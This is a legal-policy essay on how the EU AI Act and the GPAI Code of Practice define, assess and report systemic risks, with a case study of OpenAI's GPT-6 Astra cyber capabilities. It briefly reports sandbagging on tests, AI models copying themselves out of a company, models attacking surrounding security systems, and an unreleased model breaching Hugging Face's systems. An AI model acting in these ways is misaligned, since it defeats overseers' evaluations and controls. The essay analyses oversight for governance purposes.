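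Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The chairs shortened the main list to focus it on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but better addressed by the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

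The argument about other laws is only partly convincing. It fits a biased hiring tool quite well, since the Act treats such tools as high-risk systems and the tool's developer can test it on real job applications. But the drafters relied partly on the high-risk rules, which the 2026 Omnibus has postponed. Data protection and equality law still apply, but usually to the employer or the software company, neither of which can retrain the underlying model.

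The argument is also inconsistent with keeping harmful manipulation on the list, because other legal rules cover that risk too. Hacker and colleagues note that it overlaps with the systemic risks that platforms must already assess under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Act separately bans certain manipulative systems.

The argument about capabilities explains the difference better. A more capable model is plausibly better at manipulating people, because it can follow a long conversation and adapt to the person. Research shows no such simple trend for bias, as an earlier section described. This makes discrimination a weaker candidate for a list that applies to every frontier model, though it could still be a systemic risk.

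### The dispute over fundamental rights

On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council, also signed. According to Eunews (2025), they complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and insisted that this was never the intention behind the agreement. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

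Civil society groups objected to the same change and were especially worried about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) quotes the Dutch member of Parliament Kim van Sparrentak, who wanted providers to assess these risks without a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria". Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. That is possible, but the chairs' published reasons were legal, and they had been asking the Commission for some time to limit the duties to frontier risks.

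The critics' phrase "entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration. Under Measure II.3.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they can reasonably foresee, provided it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The preamble made clear that a gap in the Code does not release a provider from its duties under the Act. But the critics had a point about the effect, because a company will give less attention to risks listed "for potential consideration" than to those on the mandatory list, and the draft let it consult the optional list only "as appropriate".

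The negotiators also had a legal argument. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) and his co-signatories accused the drafters of confusing the capabilities that put a model in the systemic-risk class with the risks that such a model then poses to society. They argued that capability decides which companies have the extra duties, and that those companies must then assess all serious risks from their models, including those that don't depend on advanced capabilities.

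That would be a sensible way to write the law, and it is close to the reform that Hacker and colleagues propose, but Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The drafters therefore took the link from the Act. Some negotiators' accounts of their intentions, given a year later, carry little weight against that wording.

They have a better case that the Code cannot treat fundamental rights as irrelevant. The Act names these rights as one of the five interests, and recital 110 mentions discriminatory content, so such a Code would contradict both. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’ on code*, reports that the signatories also thought a hierarchy of systemic risks contradicted the Act. This goes too far, because the Act calls for measures proportionate to the risks, and a provider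 can hardly achieve that without giving some risks more attention than others.

The letter's signatories also answered in advance an objection about the "Union market". In a passage quoted by ANSA (2025), they warned that the consequences could "profoundly disrupt the European economy and democracy" if the most influential models took extreme political positions, helped to manipulate elections or contributed to discrimination. If that is right, large-scale harm to rights can meet the market condition even on the economic reading, though the capabilities condition is still harder for it to meet.

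### The objection that the Code goes too far

Some companies objected that the Code went too far. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a review by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, notes that Meta refused to sign because it feared damage to AI innovation in Europe. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained in July 2025 that the Code contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act, but he did not single out the list of risks.

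The objection could also be made to the list, on two grounds. The Act requires a provider to assess the systemic risks of its own model, whereas the Code presumes that every model in the class may pose the same four risks. And the definitions of two of those risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, don't require harm to health, safety or the other interests in Article 3(65), or an effect on the market.

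In a box in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, and suggested that the list might fit better in its guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, and the Guidelines of July 2025 explain which models are covered without listing risks to assess. A company that hasn't signed can therefore argue, for instance, that its model poses no systemic risk of manipulation and leave that risk out of its assessment, but a signatory can't.

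The objection to having a list at all is weak, because Article 56 expressly expects codes of practice to help identify the type and nature of systemic risks. The objection has somewhat more force against automatically including all four risks, but signatories accept this voluntarily and promise only to assess the risks, not to find that they exist. Since the depth of the work is proportionate to the risk, a provider whose model has almost no chemistry capability should be able to finish the chemical risk assessment quickly, though few providers of frontier models will be in that position.

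### Whether rights risks can return through Measure 2.1

The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. The drafters removed the optional list and turned its contents into examples that signatories must use when searching for risks. They expanded the capabilities that can cause systemic risk to include those that could lead to "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". They also added disregard for fundamental rights as an example of a model being misaligned with human values.

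People who had criticised the third draft disagreed about how much this achieved. ALLAI was satisfied on this point, because the text no longer separates "selected" from "other" risks or treats rights as secondary. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a compromise and a first level of protection but worried about how it would be implemented, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Hacker and colleagues still see a "fundamental rights gap". They accept that discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage can still be covered through Measure 2.1, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will consider them when the Code focuses so clearly on the four specified risks.

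ALLAI is right about the procedure, since a signatory that never considered discrimination would now be breaking its commitment. But the Code still divides risks as before. The "selected" risks are now called "specified" risks, and none of them is mainly about rights. The practical effect depends on what happens when a provider puts discrimination on its first list and then applies the essential characteristics.

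Two honest providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. The first compares its new model with an older one on a standard test of stereotypes and finds that the new model does slightly better. It concludes that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and excludes it. The second considers how companies will use its model. Employers used the older model to summarise CVs, but the new one can run an entire hiring process by itself, so a small bias now affects the whole decision and no human checks it. This provider concludes that the capability has made the harm much greater and keeps the risk. The Code doesn't determine which comparison is correct. The first is easier and cheaper, but the second is better, because risk includes the severity of harm and the Code directs signatories to consider a model's autonomy and its number of users.

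Providers also have a reason to prefer the first answer. Once a provider identifies a systemic risk, it has to analyse it, set criteria for accepting it and, if the risk is unacceptable, reduce it before going ahead. A provider that crosses discrimination off the list avoids this work. The Code relaxes these requirements in one respect, by letting providers use other criteria for risks beyond the four if tiers based on capabilities don't suit the risk. This is useful for discrimination, because it would be odd to set a level of capability at which bias becomes unacceptable.

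The AI Office can check the decision, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and provide this information on request. The Office also has a simpler way to strengthen the open route without changing the Code, because signatories must take into account relevant information that it publishes or sends them. If it published good evidence that frontier models make discrimination in hiring markedly worse, every signatory would have to consider that evidence, and excluding the risk would become much harder to defend.

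The public can check much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for this limited transparency. A company could have identified discrimination as a systemic risk in its confidential report to the AI Office without outsiders finding out.

The frameworks that leading companies published in 2025 suggest that they focused mostly on risks other than discrimination and harm to privacy or the environment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment, and added a threshold for harmful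 manipulation. Neither set a threshold for discrimination, privacy or the environment. All the risks they tracked fall within or close to the Code's four, which is consistent with ALLAI's argument that the Code largely formalises what these companies were already doing.

These documents are weak evidence about compliance with Measure 2.1, because both companies wrote them for worldwide use and a signatory may keep a separate assessment for the EU. It is unclear whether any provider has formally identified a systemic risk beyond the four, in 2025 or since. DutchNews, citing the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, reported the fear that companies would no longer have to test for discriminatory or racist content. Some companies do test for bias and publish the results when they release a model, so the change is more in their duties than in their practice. But publishing a bias score doesn't commit a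 company to act on it, whereas a bad enough score could delay the release if bias were an identified systemic risk.

### Updating the list

The July 2025 list still appears to be current, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has begun a review. Article 56(8) allows the Office to encourage and facilitate changes to a code, particularly when standards emerge, but sets no timetable. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first in summer 2027.

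They also wanted a way to update the Code in an emergency. In March 2025 they envisaged emergency updates for an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, but hadn't worked out who would issue them or how. In their statement on the final text, they asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases". But the Code is voluntary, and according to the third draft's preamble, signatories would need to sign any update, so a company that disliked a fifth mandatory risk could refuse to accept it.

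## What providers must do about a systemic risk

Article 55(1) of the AI Act applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model, including providers that have not signed the Code. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

The phrase "at Union level" limits the assessment to risks that matter for the EU as a whole. A provider would not have to assess a harm that could happen only in one town or only outside the EU, but few dangers from a frontier model are limited in this way. The word "possible" means the provider can't wait for proof of a danger before assessing it.

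Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't either, but it gives signatories a procedure for deciding.

### Models used only inside the company

Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise while a company is developing a model, as well as those that come from its release or use. Two other rules limit this wording, which would otherwise cover a model that never leaves the company. A company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by Henry Papadatos, concludes that the Code does not cover models used exclusively for internal AI research. Papadatos calls this a crucial gap because internal models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

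That is broadly right for a model the company never intends to release, but many internal models are covered. In a passage quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Commission's Guidelines start a model's life at the beginning of its large pre-training run. Because later versions from that run count as the same model, the duty to assess risks continuously covers them too. This leads to different results for three kinds of internal model:

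- **A model awaiting release:** The provider has to assess it during training.
- **An unreleased version of a model already on the market:** The duties apply, because both versions come from the same pre-training run.
- **A model from a new run that only the company's researchers will use:** The duties probably don't apply, unless the internal use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU.

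A coding model that keeps a public chatbot running might qualify for the exception for essential services. A model that only designs experiments for the next model probably would not, although it could be just as hard to control.

Models can be dangerous before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether Article 55 applied to that model depends partly on which pre-training run it came from and what OpenAI planned to do with it, and outsiders can't easily find out either of these things.

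Even where the duties apply, the Code is less demanding before release. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market. Until then, it may run lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses. METR's template suggests testing each time effective training computation doubles, and before new internal teams get access. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* goes further in one respect, describing an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

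### From a scenario to an estimate of risk

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. Measure 1.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the signatory to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

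For each model, the company works through a cycle that starts with scenarios. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a small criminal gang using the model to shut down hospital networks. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so if the gang could retrain the model or connect it to other software, the testers must do so too. Otherwise a low score might only show that they had not tried hard enough. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

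The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks. Testers need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Some of their tests must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions can't reveal an ability nobody thought to ask about.

The company must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". AI Frontiers considers this a major advance because companies had previously mostly compared test scores with capability thresholds, without estimating how likely harm was.

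Suppose a company expects 200 gangs a year to try to use its model for attacks on hospitals. Without safeguards, it thinks 2% would succeed and that each success would cause €50 million in damage. That makes four successful attacks and €200 million in damage a year. If its safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the expected damage falls to €20 million. If they stop only half, because users find ways around them, it is €100 million. All these inputs are guesses to some degree, and the average doesn't show the possibility of one far larger attack. The calculation is still useful because it shows the AI Office which assumptions matter most.

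### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies whether a risk of €20 million or €100 million a year would be acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, the company sets its own criteria and justifies them. AI Frontiers contrasts this lack of a fixed limit with American aviation rules, which accept less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours.

For the four specified risks, the criteria must include risk tiers. A company defines each tier by what a model can do, and may add other factors such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In its framework, the company must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

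METR's template contains a sample tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that could stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough, and the Code doesn't prescribe them.

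Reaching a tier therefore usually triggers stronger safeguards, and a company can release a model that has reached a high tier if it can justify the remaining risk. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. With METR's sample tier, a cautious company might introduce the safeguards when its model can solve four-hour challenges.

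According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI made a choice of this kind for its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. This may overstate what the model can do, but counting refusals as failures could understate it. Overstating is safer because someone may later find a way to make the model comply.

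The company must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. Four risks that are each just acceptable could be unacceptable together, but the Code has no rule for adding them up.

### The decision, the safeguards and the report

Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, it has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

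Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and giving access only to vetted users. These safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Whether they work also depends on how the provider releases the model, because a filter on the provider's servers doesn't cover copies that people download and run elsewhere.

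Commitment 6 deals with theft and unauthorised access. Each company must name the attackers it intends to resist, including at least insiders and capable criminal groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Foreign intelligence services are not on the minimum list, but the company must also plan for "other expected threat actors", and a company with one of the world's best hacking models would find it hard to argue that no government wants to steal it. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

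In a Model Report to the AI Office, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation invalid. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see examples as well as scores. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

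The report is due by the time of release, but the Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to deliver the full version if the company first sends the main justification. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for approval, whereas a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has authorised it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones. To avoid repeating the whole assessment, a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. It must meet three conditions:

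1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

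A company that uses this option doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates are unnecessary too.

Normally the reference model must have gone through the full process. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it was never assessed by the Code's methods, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception was a practical concession when the Code was new. It is becoming less useful to leading developers, whose new models easily outperform those of mid-2025, and letting providers of weak models skip some paperwork does little harm. The benchmarks are a greater concern, because they may not detect a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

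If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Independent evaluators

For all other models, Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by both the company's own staff and qualified outsiders. The outsiders must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. An evaluator that earned half its income from a single developer would struggle to meet that standard.

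The duty to appoint a qualified evaluator has an exception. If a company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint one, it may continue without one. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while few organisations can test a model's knowledge of, say, nuclear materials, but a company in a hurry might use it by setting requirements for evaluators that hardly anyone could meet.

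The AI Office has started to define who counts as a qualified external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback and concerns, and notes that the Office's views may change. Official scores would make it harder for a company to claim that it could find no suitable evaluator.

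The Code doesn't give any particular evaluator a right to test a model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A signatory can exclude AISI and still keep its commitment if it uses another qualified evaluator. Once the model is on the market, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

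### GPT-6 Astra and the top tier for cyber offence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For cyber offence, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out entirely new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

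On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer.

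On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Another test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol did so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

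These results only partly support OpenAI's decision. A model that refuses 91.5% of attempts still fails to refuse more than one in twelve, and a determined attacker can try many times, so the case for release depends heavily on the filters, monitoring and limits on access.

Outside tests broadly confirm Astra's abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI sees the results as evidence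 that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026.

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do but not of how often criminals would succeed with the public versions. Switching off the safeguards was the right way to find out which tier the models had reached, because the Code defines tiers mainly by capability. OpenAI and the AI Office also need tests with the safeguards on before they can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

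The difference between Irregular's finding and OpenAI's rating shows a problem with the tier. Both depend on how "hardened" a target is, and companies can define "hardened" differently. METR's eight-hour test is cruder but easier to measure, and the Code requires measurability.

The Preparedness Framework has no cyber tier above Critical. For the EU, OpenAI uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May and said that it applied relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. If the framework OpenAI gives the AI Office has the same top tier for cyber offence, it no longer meets Measure 4.1, because Astra has reached that tier. OpenAI would need to define a higher one.

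Under the Code, OpenAI can keep GPT-6 Astra available even though it has reached the top tier, provided the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. But because there is no higher tier, the company has not committed to any further action when a model becomes even more dangerous. A successor that could defeat a network with a full team of defenders would have the same rating as Astra. OpenAI would have to decide on further safeguards when it already had the model and wanted to release it, which tiers are supposed to prevent.

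Something similar had already happened at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework's second version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical thresholds. OpenAI worked out many of the details in August 2026, when Astra was already in training. It did slow down, at considerable cost, so the framework's general commitment had some effect.

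OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The Code requires signatories to reassess a framework when they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, and then to update it "without undue delay". OpenAI may have given the AI Office an updated framework in confidence. If it hasn't, nearly four months is a long time given how much its models have improved since August.

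### How companies translate "systemic risk"

Developers wrote most of their frameworks for worldwide use and with worse disasters in mind than the Act requires them to consider. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used much the same figures to illustrate "catastrophic" risk. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also refers to severe harm, but defines its thresholds by capabilities that, without safeguards, could lead to such harm.

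OpenAI's framework for the EU apparently has a lower threshold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a model foreseeably causing more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Those figures are nearly the same as the ones in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Blockport may have mixed up the two laws, because the framework addresses both and OpenAI uses "catastrophic risks" for California and "systemic risks" for the EU.

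If Blockport's summary is accurate, the definition is too narrow for the EU. Article 3(65) sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. An attack on hospitals that killed 40 people could result from a systemic risk, and so could a manipulation campaign that changed an election without injuring anyone. A company can use higher figures to decide when its strictest safeguards apply, but it cannot use them to leave smaller systemic risks out of the assessment.

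Signing the Code has probably made companies' lists of risks more alike. In July 2025, AI Frontiers noted that no company's framework fully covered all four specified risks. Anthropic's left out manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

### Signatories and other providers

In August 2025, the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

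Providers that haven't signed the Code can meet their Article 55 duties by another method, and they don't need risk tiers or a Model Report in the Code's format. But the Commission asks them in its Guidelines to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's and identifying the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code therefore influences even companies that rejected it, because it is the obvious standard of comparison.

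A non-signatory would have the most freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it would have to defend that decision without the Code's support. If it released a model as capable as Astra without outside testing, it could argue that its own tests were enough, because Article 55 doesn't explicitly require independent evaluators. The Commission could answer that the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that leading developers use outside testers. With a model this dangerous, the Commission would probably have the better argument, but it couldn't win simply by citing the Code.

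### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by not punishing employees who report dangers to the authorities.

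Companies may be unsure how to apply such general terms. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets them using their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also draws on general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. It uses these methods and the practices of other safety-critical industries to produce priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

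The same methods can help determine whether a large developer's head of research may also monitor the risks from that research. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that is sufficient to fulfil the measure, and it keeps the two jobs separate. Read literally, the measure doesn't require this separation, because a company may organise itself differently. But it treats managing and monitoring risks as distinct responsibilities, and the purpose of monitoring is to check people who have reasons to release a model quickly. If one person could do both jobs without any other control, the distinction would have little practical effect. The best reading is that a large company may depart from the described arrangement only if it has another way to make the monitoring independent. For a start-up with 20 employees, proportionality allows a simpler solution.

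The report is a useful guide to how the AI Office may read the commitment, because the Commission department that includes the Office published it. The Code also supports this approach, since it emphasises interpretation by purpose and requires signatories to read it in accordance with the Office's guidance. However, the report doesn't bind the courts, and the Code it interprets is voluntary.

### Whether the AI Office can reject a company's limits

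Critics object that companies largely set their own limits. AI Frontiers accepts that standard thresholds are hard to define while the science is young, but calls for future rules to set explicit levels of acceptable risk. Martino Lena argues that companies present value judgements as technical choices. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release Astra and rely mainly on the model's alignment, although the company had found Astra's reasoning harder and less reliable to monitor than that of earlier models.

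The AI Office can, however, reject the company's justification, and it is freer to do so than both critics assume. They write that following the Code gives a presumption of compliance, but Article 55(2) doesn't give signatories one. The Office receives the company's reasons in writing, can ask for more information and has enforcement powers if it finds the safeguards inadequate. A company that called a risk acceptable without explaining why would already have broken its commitment.

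This answer is weaker when the company explains its reasoning well but tolerates a lot of risk. Suppose one company accepts a 1% annual chance that its model enables a billion-euro cyberattack and another accepts only 0.1%. Both could have excellent tests and honest reports. The Office could object that 1% is too high, but neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure to support that objection. The Code's general standards help only a little, because its glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. If they all tolerated the same high risk, best practice would not rule it out. The Code often requires the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice, but it is easier for research to show how to measure and reduce a risk than how much of it society should bear.

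Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety standards, because the technology changes too fast. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring released models. Each company would have to explain its choice at every point. The Office could then compare companies and question the outliers. In the example of the two cyberattack estimates, it would at least know that one company tolerated ten times as much risk as the other. Publishing the choices would also let people outside the Office object.

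But comparing companies can't show that the whole industry is too tolerant. The Office would need its own limits to judge that, and cyber offence would be a sensible place to start because tests of hacking ability are fairly advanced. It could define a few common tiers and the minimum safeguards for each, and companies could set stricter ones. The Office could do this through guidance, without a new law, although a company could still argue that different safeguards work equally well.

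The Office can already question particular decisions. The Code requires companies to report changes that affect how well safeguards work, and one of its examples is model reasoning becoming harder for humans to read. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included monitoring the model's reasoning as part of the second layer of defence if alignment failed. The Office could therefore ask how much less reliable the monitoring had become, and whether OpenAI had increased its safety margin to compensate.

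## Which harms trigger incident reports and Commission action

Providers must look for systemic risks before any harm occurs. The AI Act uses different wording for harm that has already happened and for when the Commission may step in. A provider may therefore have to report an incident unrelated to systemic risk, and the Commission may ask it to withdraw a model without first finding that the model poses a systemic risk.

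### What counts as a serious incident

Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that results, directly or indirectly, in one of four outcomes:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
3. the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
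4. serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The four heads have different thresholds. A single death meets the first. A day-long national power cut might not meet the second, which requires disruption to be both serious and irreversible, but it would probably count under another head by causing a death or serious damage. The third head doesn't require the infringement to be serious. EU equality and data protection laws both protect fundamental rights, so on a literal reading, a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant by AI software is a serious incident. The definition gives providers no threshold for excluding minor cases, although the AI Office is unlikely to want a separate report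 on each one.

The third category also requires a signatory to report any breach of EU equality law that its model leads to, even though discrimination was dropped during drafting from the Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess.

A death can be a serious incident without involving a systemic risk. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot, built on a frontier model, tells a customer to take the wrong dose and the customer dies. The model's provider should report this. But chatbots built on much older models make the same mistake, probably more often, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. If a provider instead finds in testing that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it has identified a systemic risk of the most serious kind, but it has no incident to report because nobody has been harmed.

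Some large-scale harms might not count as serious incidents. A covert manipulation campaign could swing an election without killing anyone or damaging property. The provider would have to report it only if the campaign broke EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The scholarly paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the Act's definition of "serious incident" with recital 110 and the OECD's terminology. The OECD treats an "AI disaster" as a kind of serious incident, so its terms form a scale of increasing harm. The AI Act's terms do not form such a scale, because "serious incident" refers to harm that has occurred and "systemic risk" to harm that could occur.

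### How the Code applies the definition to models

The definition covers AI systems, but Article 55 binds the providers of models. In the pharmacy example, the system is the chatbot, and the model's provider could object that its model worked normally and the pharmacy's software was at fault. Recital 115, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, connects the two by requiring a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But "causes" could exclude cases in which the model was only one of several factors.

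The Code removes most of this doubt for its signatories. Under Commitment 9 in the European Commission's published chapter, they must report if their model's involvement led directly or indirectly to the harm, or if they suspect this "with reasonable likelihood". They don't have to establish fault first, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Barring exceptional circumstances, the first report is due within a fixed number of days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

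| Harm | Named in Article 3(49)? | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

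A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. This is probably because an attack may still be spreading, and an early warning can help other potential victims.

The five-day category causes a legal problem because Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority for any term the Act defines. On a strict reading, a breach is therefore reportable only if it also causes one of the four kinds of harm the article lists, such as serious harm to property. On a wider reading, signatories have agreed to report every serious breach. The glossary better supports the strict reading, but that reading makes the duty hard to apply. A company would have five days to report a break-in but might need longer to find out whether it had caused one of those harms, so a prudent signatory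 will report it anyway.

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the response. The root cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may combine similar incidents in one report, and the level of detail can depend on severity, which makes the low threshold for fundamental rights more manageable.

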